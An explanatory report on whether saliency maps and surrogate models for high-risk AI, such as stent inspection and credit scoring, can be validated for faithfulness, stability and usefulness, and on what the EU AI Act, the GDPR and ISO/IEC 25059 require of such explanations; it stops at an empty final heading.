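# Explainability requirements for high-risk AI: saliency maps, surrogate models and whether their outputs can be validated

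## Saliency maps, surrogate models and what validating them would mean

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's output that a separate procedure generates after the model is trained. Two kinds are widely used. A saliency map, or heatmap, colours the parts of an image according to how much they contributed to the output. A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates a complex one and is easier for people to read. Regulation has increased interest in both. The EU AI Act requires companies that put high-risk AI systems on the market ("providers") to make the systems' outputs interpretable. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, describe what has become the usual routine, in which developers train the strongest model available, attach an explanation method afterwards, and present its heatmap as a window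 into the model's reasoning. Whether the heatmap reflects that reasoning is a separate question from whether the model performs well, and it is much less settled.

### Two models that decide

Stents, pacemakers and heart valves belong to Class III, the highest-risk class of medical device, and manufacturers inspect them for visible defects at several stages. *Navigating the EU AI Act* (Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran, 2025) examines what a manufacturer faces when a neural network takes over that inspection. The network takes a photograph of each device, stored as a long list of brightness values, and produces a score for how likely the device is to be defective. The factory sets a threshold, and devices that score above it fail while the rest move on. A model that sorts inputs into classes like this is called a classifier.

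A bank's model for loan applications works the same way, but with a much shorter input. It receives the loan amount, the duration, the applicant's savings, the state of the current account and about a dozen other entries, and returns a score for the risk of default, which a threshold turns into a yes or a no. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) note in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* that the AI Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. Zanon Diaz and his co-authors infer the inspection network's high-risk label from the class of the device.

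Engineers supply labelled photographs, and an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters (its internal numbers) until the scores agree with the labels, so nobody writes down the rule that leads from photograph to score. In an older inspection program, a line of code might compute the average brightness of a marked region and compare it with a limit, and an engineer could check that line with a few borderline parts. Zanon Diaz and colleagues point out that a deep network has no such line to check, because it works on features that took shape during training. The four networks that Jia and colleagues trained to sort defects on semiconductor wafers had between 5 and 27 million parameters, and an engineer who read them all would still not know why a particular wafer failed.

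That ignorance is a problem in medical manufacturing, where real defects are rare and product photographs look much alike. According to *Dual-Mode Deep Anomaly Detection for Medical Manufacturing* (2025), models trained on such small, uniform sets of images quickly overfit, learning incidental features of the training images along with the defects. An explanation is attractive here because it might show that a model relies on those incidental features.

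Many saliency methods build on the gradient, which takes little compute to obtain from a neural network. The gradient lists, for each pixel, how fast the score would rise or fall if that pixel became slightly brighter.

### One heatmap and one stand-in

Suppose the inspection network fails a stent with a score of 0.93. A saliency method gives every pixel a number meant to measure how much it contributed to that score. Assigning a number to each input feature in this way is called feature attribution. When the numbers are laid over the photograph as colours, the metal mesh is blue nearly everywhere, with a red patch on one strut that also has a scratch. The quality engineer sees both and concludes that the network found the scratch.

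Heatmaps can also suggest that a model reached the right answer for the wrong reason. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) gives the example of a detector that correctly flagged a photograph of a wooden board with a liquid stain. The heatmap's high values were on the vertical wood grain, which was present throughout the picture, instead of on the stain. The review calls this a "Clever Hans" effect, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its master's reactions. A provider would want to find such a flaw before releasing the product, but can rely on the diagnosis only if the heatmap accurately shows what the detector used.

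For the loan model, the bank might fit a surrogate, which is a simpler model, such as a weighted sum of a few features or a short decision tree, adjusted to reproduce the complex model's answers. A global surrogate does this for all applicants, and a local surrogate only for cases close to one applicant. LIME, the best-known local method, searches for a simple function that uses only some of the original variables and stays close to the complex model around a single point, as *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) explains for credit scoring. In a loan example from the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021), the complex model gave a customer a default probability of 1 and LIME's simple model gave 0.99. The simple model's weights serve as the explanation. For example, they might show that low savings raised the risk most, followed by the loan's long duration.

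### What engineers mean by validation

In manufacturing, validation means confirming, through "objective evidence", that a thing meets the requirements of a specific intended use. The US standards institute NIST adopts this definition in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), citing ISO 9000, the international vocabulary of quality management. Guidance from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, applies the requirement to production software. According to its *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), manufacturers must validate software that automates inspection, and the amount of evidence should grow with the harm a failure could do. Software that decides whether a product is acceptable, with little human review, generally falls in the high-risk group.

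The criteria have to exist before the test. Zanon Diaz and colleagues give the figures typical of high-risk inspections: 95% confidence that the inspection catches a defect at least 99% of the time. A common formula turns these into a sample size, on the condition that the inspection misses nothing at all during the study. With confidence $C$ and reliability $R$,

$$n=\left\lceil \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}\right\rceil=\left\lceil \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99}\right\rceil=299.$$

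An inspection that caught only 99% of defects would have a probability of $0.99^{299}$, just under 5%, of getting through 299 trials without a miss. Completing 299 trials without a miss is therefore good evidence that the true detection rate is at least 99%.

The same protocol is hard to write for the heatmap. The factory knows which test stents have scratches because people have examined them, but it has no test stents with a known correct heatmap. The correct heatmap depends on what the network computes, which is unknown to begin with, so it is unclear what would count as a miss. Zanon Diaz and colleagues found no guidelines on how to structure such a validation or define an acceptable output.

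The intended use is often missing as well. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, observe that the field has "no consensus on their intended purpose". For a photograph of a dog, they distinguish "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?", and a map suited to one question may be poorly suited to the other. An inspector has the same two questions about a stent: why the network classified it as defective, and why it classified the mark as a scratch rather than a harmless reflection. The FDA lets manufacturers examine each function of a program according to its own intended use. By that logic, a heatmap that developers use for debugging would need less supporting evidence than one that an inspector uses to overrule a rejection.

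The question "is this explanation valid?" is too broad to test. It combines at least three questions that need different evidence: whether the explanation is faithful to the model, whether it is stable, and whether it is useful to the person who receives it.

### Faithfulness, and why a convincing picture is no evidence of it

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, says that a heatmap should mark all the image regions that substantially influence the output, and no others.

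Jacovi and Goldberg argue that experts cannot judge by eye whether an explanation is accurate, because anyone who could would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also object to scoring maps against expert markings. An outline drawn around the scratch records what the network ought to depend on, so if the network depends on something else, a faithful map will score badly. They think the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, and believes the explanation describes how the model reached its prediction.

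A proper test needs something the explanation cannot influence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) calls this condition independence, meaning that the check must be able to refute the explanation. Editing the scratch out of the photograph and running the network again is such a check, but an indirect one. Researchers cannot observe the model's decision process directly, so they rely on proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that proxies carry different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

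Surrogates seem easier to validate, because their outputs can be compared directly with the model's. The degree of match is called fidelity. For yes-or-no decisions, *Accurate and Intuitive Contextual Explanations using Linear Model Trees* (2020) defines it as the share of cases in which surrogate and model give the same label, so agreement on 970 of 1,000 applicants is a fidelity of 97%. For scores, *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses $R^2$, the proportion of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate's outputs account for. Both measures are easy to compute and to write into an acceptance criterion.

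But high fidelity shows only that a surrogate reproduces the model's outputs, not that it explains how the model produced them. Treating fidelity as proof of the explanation assumes, as Jacovi and Goldberg make explicit, that two models which make the same predictions also arrive at them in the same way. That assumption is hard to defend. The 2021 survey lists as a drawback of surrogates that decision trees with different structures can imitate the same complex model. Suppose applicants with low savings nearly always have a low current account balance too. One tree splits on savings, another on the current account, and both reach 97% fidelity. They cannot both describe what the loan model computes, and they give different advice to an applicant who wants to know which balance to raise.

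Perfect faithfulness is not a sensible requirement, because an explanation simplifies the model and so will depart from it somewhere. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore ask for a graded standard, under which a method could be faithful enough for a particular task or region of inputs. They left defining the grades as an open challenge.

### Stability

An explanation is stable if it changes little when the input, the random seed or the settings change in ways that should not matter. The seed can affect an explanation because popular methods work by sampling. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) notes that both LIME and SHAP, which divides a model's score among the input features, are approximations with a random component.

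*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the explanation of a single decision can vary. A model refuses Alice a loan with high confidence, and SHAP ranks the credit amount, her existing credit lines and the loan duration as the top reasons. When the bank runs the same procedure again on the same model and application, the top three are her savings, her current account and her credit history. The refusal is unchanged, but the two lists have no entry in common. Hwang and colleagues also found that measuring the overall numerical distance between two attributions can make them look stable even when the top of the ranking, which is the part Alice reads, changes substantially.

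Stability is only weak evidence for an explanation, even though instability is strong evidence against one. On the wafer images, Jia and colleagues applied Grad-CAM, a saliency method that uses gradients, to a network with about 96% accuracy. The maps showed nearly the same red blob in the upper left corner for all nine classes of wafer, and their correlation with the position of the defects was 0.04, in effect zero. When the researchers rotated the wafers slightly, shifted them or added noise, the maps still scored 0.83 on average for similarity, where 1 means identical. This is to be expected, because a blob that hardly depends on the wafer will change little when the wafer changes slightly. In the usual display, many of the maps looked more sensible because the wafer showed through the transparent colours, so the blob seemed to share some of the wafer's structure.

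### Usefulness

The third question is whether the explanation improves the decisions of the person who receives it. The answer depends on who that person is, since the inspector has to decide whether to overrule the network, and Alice has to decide whether to appeal or to save more and reapply. Better decisions do not show that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier with a rigged heatmap that highlights random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking maps and distrust the others, and their decisions improve even though every map misrepresents what the classifier computed.

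### A convincing heatmap that fails all three

In the stent example, an engineer retouches the photograph to smooth the scratched strut, and the score drops only from 0.93 to 0.91. The network must depend mainly on something else, perhaps the glare of a clamp that held most of the defective samples in the training set. The map's red patch on the scratch was unfaithful, but it was persuasive because it fell where a person would look. Jia and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they tested four networks on photographs of manufactured goods with known defects. The map that overlapped best with the true defects scored 0.24 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, against 0.10 to 0.14 for the other three. Yet that map's highlighted pixels mattered least to its network, whose confidence stayed high longest when the researchers erased them first. The comparison illustrates that a plausible map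 can be unfaithful, but it is weak evidence about which method is better because they trained each network only once.

Next, the lamp above the production line dims a little. The score stays at 0.93, but the red patch moves from the strut to the clamp, so the map is unstable as well. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* reviews earlier studies which found that changes too small to see can alter a saliency map. The researchers in those studies designed the changes to disrupt the map, and an ageing lamp may well have less effect, but a provider would have to test that.

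Finally, the factory compares inspectors who see the map with inspectors who do not. Both groups let the same number of the network's mistakes through, because the red patch nearly always covers some visible mark that could justify a rejection.

A heatmap can be roughly right about a model and still omit information its reader needs. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) examines a simple detector that gives each product photograph an anomaly score based on its distance from photographs of flawless products. The heatmaps lay largely on the real defects, with some spill into the background, and the detector missed only 4% of defective items. When the researchers switched to a better routine for shrinking the photographs, which smooths them in the process, the detector missed 26%. It had depended on very fine detail that the smoothing removed,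 and the researchers could identify this only with a further analysis that split the image into coarse and fine patterns. The heatmap showed where in the picture the detail was but not what kind of detail the detector used, which an engineer would need to know to decide whether the inspection would survive a routine software update.

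## What EU law requires to be explained

The EU AI Act imposes duties of documentation, transparency and human oversight on companies and gives some people a right to an explanation of a decision. All of these depend on whether the AI system counts as high-risk. The Act does not name an explanation method or require explanations to be faithful or stable. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, contains an older right that applies whether or not the system is high-risk. In a case about this right, the Court of Justice of the European Union came closest to describing what an explanation must contain.

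### Which systems are high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of what people use it for. In the European Commission's online edition of the Act, Article 6 sets two conditions for the first case. The system must be a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device, toy or lift, or a safety component of one. The product law must also require an outside body to assess the product before sale. A program that reads heart scans for a cardiologist can meet both conditions, since software can be a medical device in its own right.

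Annex III lists uses in areas such as biometrics, education, employment, policing and access to essential services. The loan model falls under this annex. The European Commission gives the example of a system that scores a person's creditworthiness from payment behaviour and income to support a decision on consumer credit or a mortgage. Article 6 exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task, but never those that profile people. Credit scoring is profiling, so the exemption does not cover the loan model.

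Whether the stent inspection network is high-risk is less clear than Zanon Diaz and colleagues suggested when they inferred its status from the class of the device. The network stays in the factory, so it may not be a "component" of the stent. An amendment of July 2026 also excludes systems that perform only non-safety quality control, though not systems whose failure would endanger health. The Commission's guidance page, *High-risk AI in regulated products*, counts detecting worn parts as a safety function if their failure could hurt someone. A network that checks heart valves for cracks is much closer to that example than one that checks the printing on the box. A manufacturer that treats its inspection network as high-risk is being cautious, since the question is unsettled.

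The Act divides the duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its professional work. If a bank buys its loan model from a software company, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds a model for its own use is both.

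### Documentation for the authorities

Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. The documentation is for national authorities and notified bodies, the organisations that assess certain products before sale. The article does not give the deployer or Alice, the refused loan applicant, access to it.

Annex IV lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation, which concern the system as a whole. The provider must set out the system's general logic, its main design choices, what it optimises for and "the relevance of the different parameters". "Parameters" could mean a network's internal numbers, but nobody can usefully describe the relevance of millions of them one by one. It could also mean the inputs, such as savings or loan duration, in which case a provider might try to describe their relevance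 with a global surrogate or with feature attributions averaged over many applicants.

Annex IV also requires an assessment of the technical measures that deployers need to interpret outputs. The provider must record its testing procedures and the metrics it used to measure accuracy, robustness and compliance with the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, which include the transparency rule in Article 13. It must also include signed and dated test reports. A provider that relies on a heatmap to satisfy Article 13 would therefore seem to have to give the authorities some account of how it tested the heatmap. This duty is an inference from general wording, but it is the closest the Act comes to requiring providers to validate explanations. Annex IV specifies no metric or passing score for such tests.

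### Transparency towards the deployer

Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret their outputs and use them properly. Providers must also supply instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, and the arrangements for human oversight. These instructions describe the system as a whole, but the design duty refers to outputs, which deployers receive one at a time.

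It is debatable whether this requires technical explanations. The argument that it does starts with the word "designed". Paragraph 1 governs how the provider builds the system, and paragraph 2 deals separately with the instructions, so paragraph 1 would add very little if good instructions were always enough. Paragraph 3 then requires the instructions to describe the technical measures "put in place" to help deployers interpret outputs, which seems to presuppose that such measures exist. On this reading, a score of 0.93 alone is not enough, and the quality engineer should receive something that shows why the network rejected this stent.

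The case for a modest reading rests on the Act's qualifications. Transparency has to be sufficient, and of "an appropriate type and degree". The instructions must describe, only "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information that explains its output, which would be odd wording if every system had to have that ability. The Act also lists explaining an output and interpreting an output in separate points, and the two differ. If the manual states that 97 in 100 of the stents scoring above 0.9 in testing had a real defect, the engineer can interpret 0.93 without knowing how the network arrived at it.

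The text creates no general duty to attach a post-hoc explanation to each output, so the modest reading is the better one on that narrow point. But a good manual is not always enough, because the provider has not met the design duty if deployers cannot use the outputs properly even with the manual. How much information deployers need depends on their task. An operator who only removes rejected stents from the line can work from the score, while an inspector with authority to overrule a rejection may need to know what in the input led to it.

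On either reading, Article 13 requires accuracy figures for the system but sets no accuracy requirement for the explanation. However, the instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear", and this applies to anything they say about a heatmap. If they say that "red areas show what the network relied on" and the heatmap is unfaithful, the statement is incorrect, and the provider has a problem with Article 13 that it would not have had without the heatmap. The provider could reduce this risk by claiming less, for example that the map is an approximate aid to locating marks worth a second look, though that claim would also need evidence, of a different kind.

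### Human oversight and automation bias

Article 14 requires the provider to build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider may build oversight measures into the product, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. This directly benefits the overseers the deployer appoints, such as the inspector at the end of the stent line.

Overseers must be able to understand the capacities and limitations of the system as a whole and notice when it behaves abnormally. They must also be able to interpret individual outputs correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available", and to disregard or reverse an output "in any particular situation". Heatmaps and surrogates are obvious candidates for such tools, but the wording "for example" and "available" does not require anyone to provide them. The power to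 override is a better argument for explaining individual outputs, because the average error rate in the manual does not help an inspector decide which rejections to reverse.

Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. Explanations complicate this duty because a heatmap might expose a bad rejection or make every rejection look reasonable, as in the stent factory. A provider could satisfy the words "remain aware" with a paragraph in the training material, even if inspectors went on accepting the same mistakes. The broader requirement that oversight be effective suggests a stricter duty, but Article 14 does not define a measure of effectiveness or require providers to test whether an explanation reduces the bias.

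The Act sets a concrete oversight rule for remote biometric identification but has no comparable rule for explanations. With some exceptions for policing and border control, a deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it.

### The affected person's right

Article 86 gives Alice her own right to an explanation from the deployer, here the bank. She can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers a single decision that the deployer makes on the basis of an Annex III system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

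Article 86 does not cover critical infrastructure (point 2 of Annex III) or any Annex I products, so a patient with a faulty stent could not use it to learn why the inspection network passed the device. EU or national law may create further exceptions, and the article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

Alice can demand an explanation of the decision, which may rest on more than the model's output. If a loan officer weighed the score together with a recent job loss, the main elements of the decision include the job loss, which a list of SHAP values for the score would miss. If the officer simply followed the score, the explanation can hardly be meaningful unless it covers what drove the score. BEUC, the European consumer federation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable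 consumers to challenge decisions effectively. A list of reasons that changes completely when the bank reruns SHAP would be useless to her by that standard, although Article 86 contains no stability test.

The Act does not expressly require a software provider to give the bank what it needs to answer Alice. Article 13 ties the required degree of transparency to the obligations in Section 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but the bank's duty to Alice comes from Article 86, which is in a different chapter. A careful bank would therefore require the provider's help in the purchase contract.

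### The GDPR and the Dun & Bradstreet judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions such as explicit consent. When an organisation makes such a decision, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Both articles apply to simple scoring formulas as well as neural networks. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court of Justice held in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if the client "draws strongly" on it, so the rules can cover the company that produces the score even when the client takes the final step.

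The Court turned to the content of the explanation in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025 and better known as Dun & Bradstreet Austria, after the scoring company. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing insufficient. The customer wanted to know the logic behind the assessment. The dispute reached the Administrative Court in Vienna, which asked the Court of Justice how much the company had to reveal.

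Customers may require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their personal data to reach the result, according to a passage quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must enable them to understand and challenge the decision. Handing over the algorithm or a complex formula does not meet that standard. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell customers how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different.

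The word "actually" matters for surrogate models because, of the two decision trees that each matched the loan model on 97% of applicants, at most one can describe the procedure that the bank applied to Alice. The bank could reply that the Court asked for principles, not every computational step, and that a good approximation conveys those principles, but this would be more convincing with evidence beyond the 97%. The Court's own suggestion is easier to verify. If the bank tells Alice that €2,000 more in savings would have turned the refusal into an approval, anyone with access to the model can check by entering the higher figure. That statement leaves out most of what the model does, but it describes the model itself rather than a surrogate.

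A company cannot refuse outright to give an explanation by citing trade secrets. According to Data Protection Hub's summary of the judgment, the company explains the procedure and principles instead of disclosing the algorithm, and closed proceedings are available where secrets stand in the way. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot replace this weighing with a general exclusion, as an Austrian provision did. The procedure can also help with validation, because an authority that receives the details of a scoring system is able to compare them with the explanation the customer received. The Court did not say how authorities should make that comparison or how large a discrepancy they should tolerate.

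Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to explanation, so a fully automated refusal will normally still fall under the GDPR. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc considers the newer right useful but questions how much it adds if the GDPR already contains a right to explanation. The newer right adds protection most clearly when a person consults a score when making the decision but does not rely on it heavily enough for the GDPR's rule to apply.

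### When the duties apply

The GDPR's duties are in force, but most of the AI Act's are not, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026, was published in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. It did not change the wording of the AI Act's Articles 13, 14 and 86. In Article 11, it extended a simplified documentation form, already promised to small and medium-sized companies, to somewhat larger ones.

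Articles 11, 13 and 14 now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems (originally 2 August 2026) and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems (originally 2 August 2027). The Parliament and Council justified the delay mainly on the grounds that harmonised standards and national authorities were not ready in time. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private bank could therefore keep using an unchanged loan model for years without Article 13 applying to it.

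Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the postponement covers only the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems and Article 86 is outside that chapter. But the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is postponed, and the exemption for systems already on the market also covers their deployers. Someone in Alice's position who invoked Article 86 today could expect the bank to raise both points, and would do better to begin with the GDPR.

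The Commission may also reduce the requirements for Annex I products. By 2 August 2027, it must specify where product law, such as the rules on medical devices, already gives equivalent protection, and it may limit Articles 9 to 15, including Articles 13 and 14, in those cases. The Act no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation by August 2028.

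Official guidance does not yet address what Article 13 requires of an explanation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for consultation in May, help providers determine whether their systems are high-risk. Its adopted *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* concern Article 50, which covers matters such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot. The amended Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15. These could settle what Article 13 requires, but the Act sets no deadline for them.

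## What EN ISO/IEC 25059 and other standards say about explanations

The AI Act leaves much of the technical detail to standards, so a manufacturer would look there to find out how accurate a heatmap must be. Zanon Diaz and colleagues read EN ISO/IEC 25059, a quality standard for AI systems, as recommending saliency maps or surrogate models. The published text gives that reading little support, because it treats transparency mainly as a matter of documentation and has no characteristic called explainability. A newer document, ISO/IEC TS 6254, covers explanations directly, but its definitions don't require an explanation to be faithful to the model.

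### A quality model is a checklist

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC maintain SQuaRE, a series of standards on software quality. ISO/IEC 25059 extends the series to AI systems (ISO/IEC, 2023). It sets out a quality model, which is a list of characteristics, such as reliability or usability, each divided into sub-characteristics with short definitions. The list gives engineers, customers and auditors shared terms for specifying and measuring quality. A company can also check its own requirements against the list for omissions.

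A quality model sets no thresholds, so the stent manufacturer decides which of the listed characteristics matter for the inspection network and writes its own requirements for them. The requirements in this table are invented examples.

| Sub-characteristic | Definition, shortened | What the manufacturer might write | Where the standard refers readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | The system provides correct results with the needed precision | The network catches at least 99% of defects, with 95% confidence | ISO/IEC TS 4213, for ways to measure classifiers |
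| Robustness | The system stays correct under any circumstances | The detection rate holds when the lamp dims by 10% | The ISO/IEC 24029 series, for ways to assess neural networks |
| Intervenability | An operator can step in soon enough to prevent harm | An operator can stop the line within two seconds | ISO/IEC 22989, for the related concept of controllability |
| Transparency | Appropriate information about the system reaches the people concerned | The manual describes the training images and the error rates | ISO/IEC TR 24028, for a discussion of "some aspects" |

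The manufacturer has to choose target values for correctness and robustness, but it can find methods for measuring both in the documents named. For transparency, it has only a discussion to work from, so it would also have to devise the measure.

The manufacturer could also apply the first two rows to the heatmap, since the heatmap is an output of the product. Robustness would then be close to stability, and the factory could test it by dimming the lamp and measuring how far the red patch moves. Functional correctness would be close to faithfulness, but the usual measures for classifiers need known answers, which the factory does not have for its heatmaps.

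### Transparency as information about the system

CEN, the European standards committee, adopted the text "without any modification" in August 2024, according to the endorsement notice in the European edition (ISO/IEC, 2024). The European and international versions therefore have the same wording and clause numbers.

Transparency appears twice because the standard contains two quality models. Clause 5 covers product quality, meaning the properties of the system itself, and clause 5.6 places transparency under usability. Clause 6 covers quality in use, meaning how well the system serves people in practice, and clause 6.3 places transparency under satisfaction. Clause 3.1.5 defines transparency as the "degree to which appropriate information about the AI system is communicated to relevant stakeholders".

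That definition concerns information about the system rather than about one output, which is what a heatmap provides. The examples of transparency information in clause 5.6 have the same emphasis: the system's functions, parts and interfaces, the models it uses, the training and test data, performance benchmarks, logs, and the management practices of the organisation responsible. A manufacturer could supply everything on that list without explaining why the network rejected a particular stent. This resembles the modest reading of the AI Act's Article 13, under which a good manual can be enough for some users.

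One sentence in clause 5.6 goes further and states that a transparent system records or shows what happens inside it, with the help of data files and "introspection tools". The sentences that follow describe data that engineers can track from step to step, with rules, exceptions and errors recorded. That suits the older rule-based inspection program better than a neural network, whose log would consist of intermediate numbers with no readable rules. The description also makes it less likely that "introspection tools" include saliency methods, though one could argue that they do.

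The draft that ISO/IEC (2022) circulated for voting put more weight on inspection than the final version does. In the draft, transparency included how "amenable" data about the system's processes was to external inspection, and communication had to suit the objectives and know-how of its recipients. The final clause omits both phrases, but still describes a system with low transparency as one whose internal workings are difficult to inspect from outside.

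The published standard uses the word "explainability" but does not define it or include it among the named characteristics. Clause 5.6 mentions that transparency can assist with explainability, which implies that the two are different. A note to another definition lists explainability as a social and ethical concern, alongside privacy and labour practices. In a 2024 paper, researchers at the German institute Fraunhofer IKS had to add explainability to their quality model. Their addition illustrates how a company can fill the gap, but it does not show what European authorities would accept.

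### The claim about saliency maps

Zanon Diaz and colleagues write that EN ISO/IEC 25059 and similar standards recommend explainability tools "such as saliency maps or surrogate models". They acknowledge that the standards use "should" rather than "shall", but expect the recommendation to be effectively mandatory for high-risk systems.

Under ISO's drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement that a company must meet to claim conformity with the standard, "should" marks a recommendation, and "can" means only that something is possible. Clause 5.6 contains neither a "shall" nor a "should", and it does not mention saliency maps or surrogate models. The only "shall" in clause 5 concerns how to interpret characteristics that the standard carries over unchanged from ISO/IEC 25010, the general software model.

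A recommendation would therefore have to be in clause 6 or an annex. Clause 6 is two pages long and covers transparency and social and ethical risks. The three annexes cover the SQuaRE series, the relation between risk-based and quality-based approaches, and the term "performance". All three are "informative", which means that they add no requirements. Zanon Diaz and colleagues do not give a clause number for the recommendation. They cite clause 5.5 for a related statement, that inspection results must be interpretable, but that clause is about robustness and does not mention interpretability.

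The claim is unconfirmed, and there is reason to doubt it. A sentence in clause 6 could still support it, but a manufacturer should ask for that sentence before basing a compliance plan on the claim. The paper's concluding section goes further and attributes the expectation that high-risk systems support saliency maps or surrogates to the AI Act rather than to a standard, although the Act names no explanation method.

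ISO's web page for the standard's new edition may have added to the confusion. It lists explainability among the things the quality model accounts for, which would lead most readers to expect a characteristic of that name.

Zanon Diaz and colleagues make a stronger case about the difficulties that such a recommendation would cause. Not every model supports these tools, because support depends on how the model is built and what access the provider has to it. They also write that the standards do not define how to validate a heatmap or surrogate. This is true of EN ISO/IEC 25059 because it is a quality model, and a quality model does not set a passing score for anything, including the accuracy of the AI system.

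They contrast the European approach with draft FDA guidance on AI that supports regulatory decisions. The draft does not mention explainability tools. In it, the FDA asks companies to describe how they developed the model and how it reaches its conclusions, to report performance with confidence intervals, and to disclose known limitations, including possible sources of bias. Judging by the published wording of clause 5.6, the two approaches are closer than this contrast suggests, because both rely mostly on documentation.

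### Legal weight

The letters "EN" mean that a text is a European standard, which does not by itself give it legal effect under the AI Act. CEN's approval of EN ISO/IEC 25059 obliged national standards bodies to adopt the text by February 2025 and withdraw any conflicting standards, but it placed no duty on manufacturers.

A harmonised standard begins with a request from the Commission. For the AI Act, JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, writes the text, and the Commission can then cite it in the Official Journal. Once the standard is cited, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements of the Act that the standard covers. Following a cited standard is still voluntary, but a provider who chooses another way has to show compliance without that presumption.

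EN ISO/IEC 25059 gives no such presumption unless the Commission cites it. Zanon Diaz and colleagues are inconsistent about whether it is harmonised. They first list it among documents that JTC 21 has referred to but that nobody has confirmed as harmonised, and later call it a harmonised standard when they discuss saliency maps.

By October 2026 only one harmonised standard for the Act had been published, EN 18286 on quality management. Quality management covers how a company organises its work, including who is responsible for testing and what records they keep. An auditor could use such a standard to check whether the stent manufacturer has a procedure for testing its heatmaps, but not to judge whether the heatmaps are accurate.

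This weakens the prediction that a "should" will be mandatory in practice, but does not refute it. Article 8 of the Act requires providers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, and a published standard is evidence of what experts consider normal practice, whether or not the Commission has cited it. Medical manufacturers are also used to auditors asking why they departed from a recommendation. An auditor might accept a written reason for doing so, such as that the heatmap failed a faithfulness test and would have misled inspectors, but could not accept one for failing to meet a requirement.

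### The second edition

ISO and IEC are revising the standard, but the revision does not fill the gap. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025) lists four main changes. Two align the text with newer versions of the general software standards, one adds a separate model for the quality of AI services, and one adds environmental sustainability as a sub-characteristic.

The draft's product model has nine characteristics divided into 46 sub-characteristics, and explainability is not one of them. Transparency keeps its old definition, but the heading it falls under is renamed from "usability" to "interaction capability". DIN (2025), the German standards body, published the draft's table of contents, which again has one clause on transparency under product quality (5.6) and another under quality in use (now 6.2), but no heading that mentions explainability.

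The new service model includes "traceability", which the draft defines as the degree to which people can trace a service's outcomes to or from "the user needs". This does not seem to require an explanation of individual results. A bank could trace a credit score to the need for a quick lending decision without learning which of Alice's savings or account entries lowered it.

National bodies voted on the draft between December 2025 and March 2026. By September 2026, *ISO/IEC 25059*, a page on arc42's software architecture website, described the text as a final draft, the last stage before publication. CEN gives 18 July 2027 as the publication date for the European version, so the 2023 text is still current.

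### A specification about explanations

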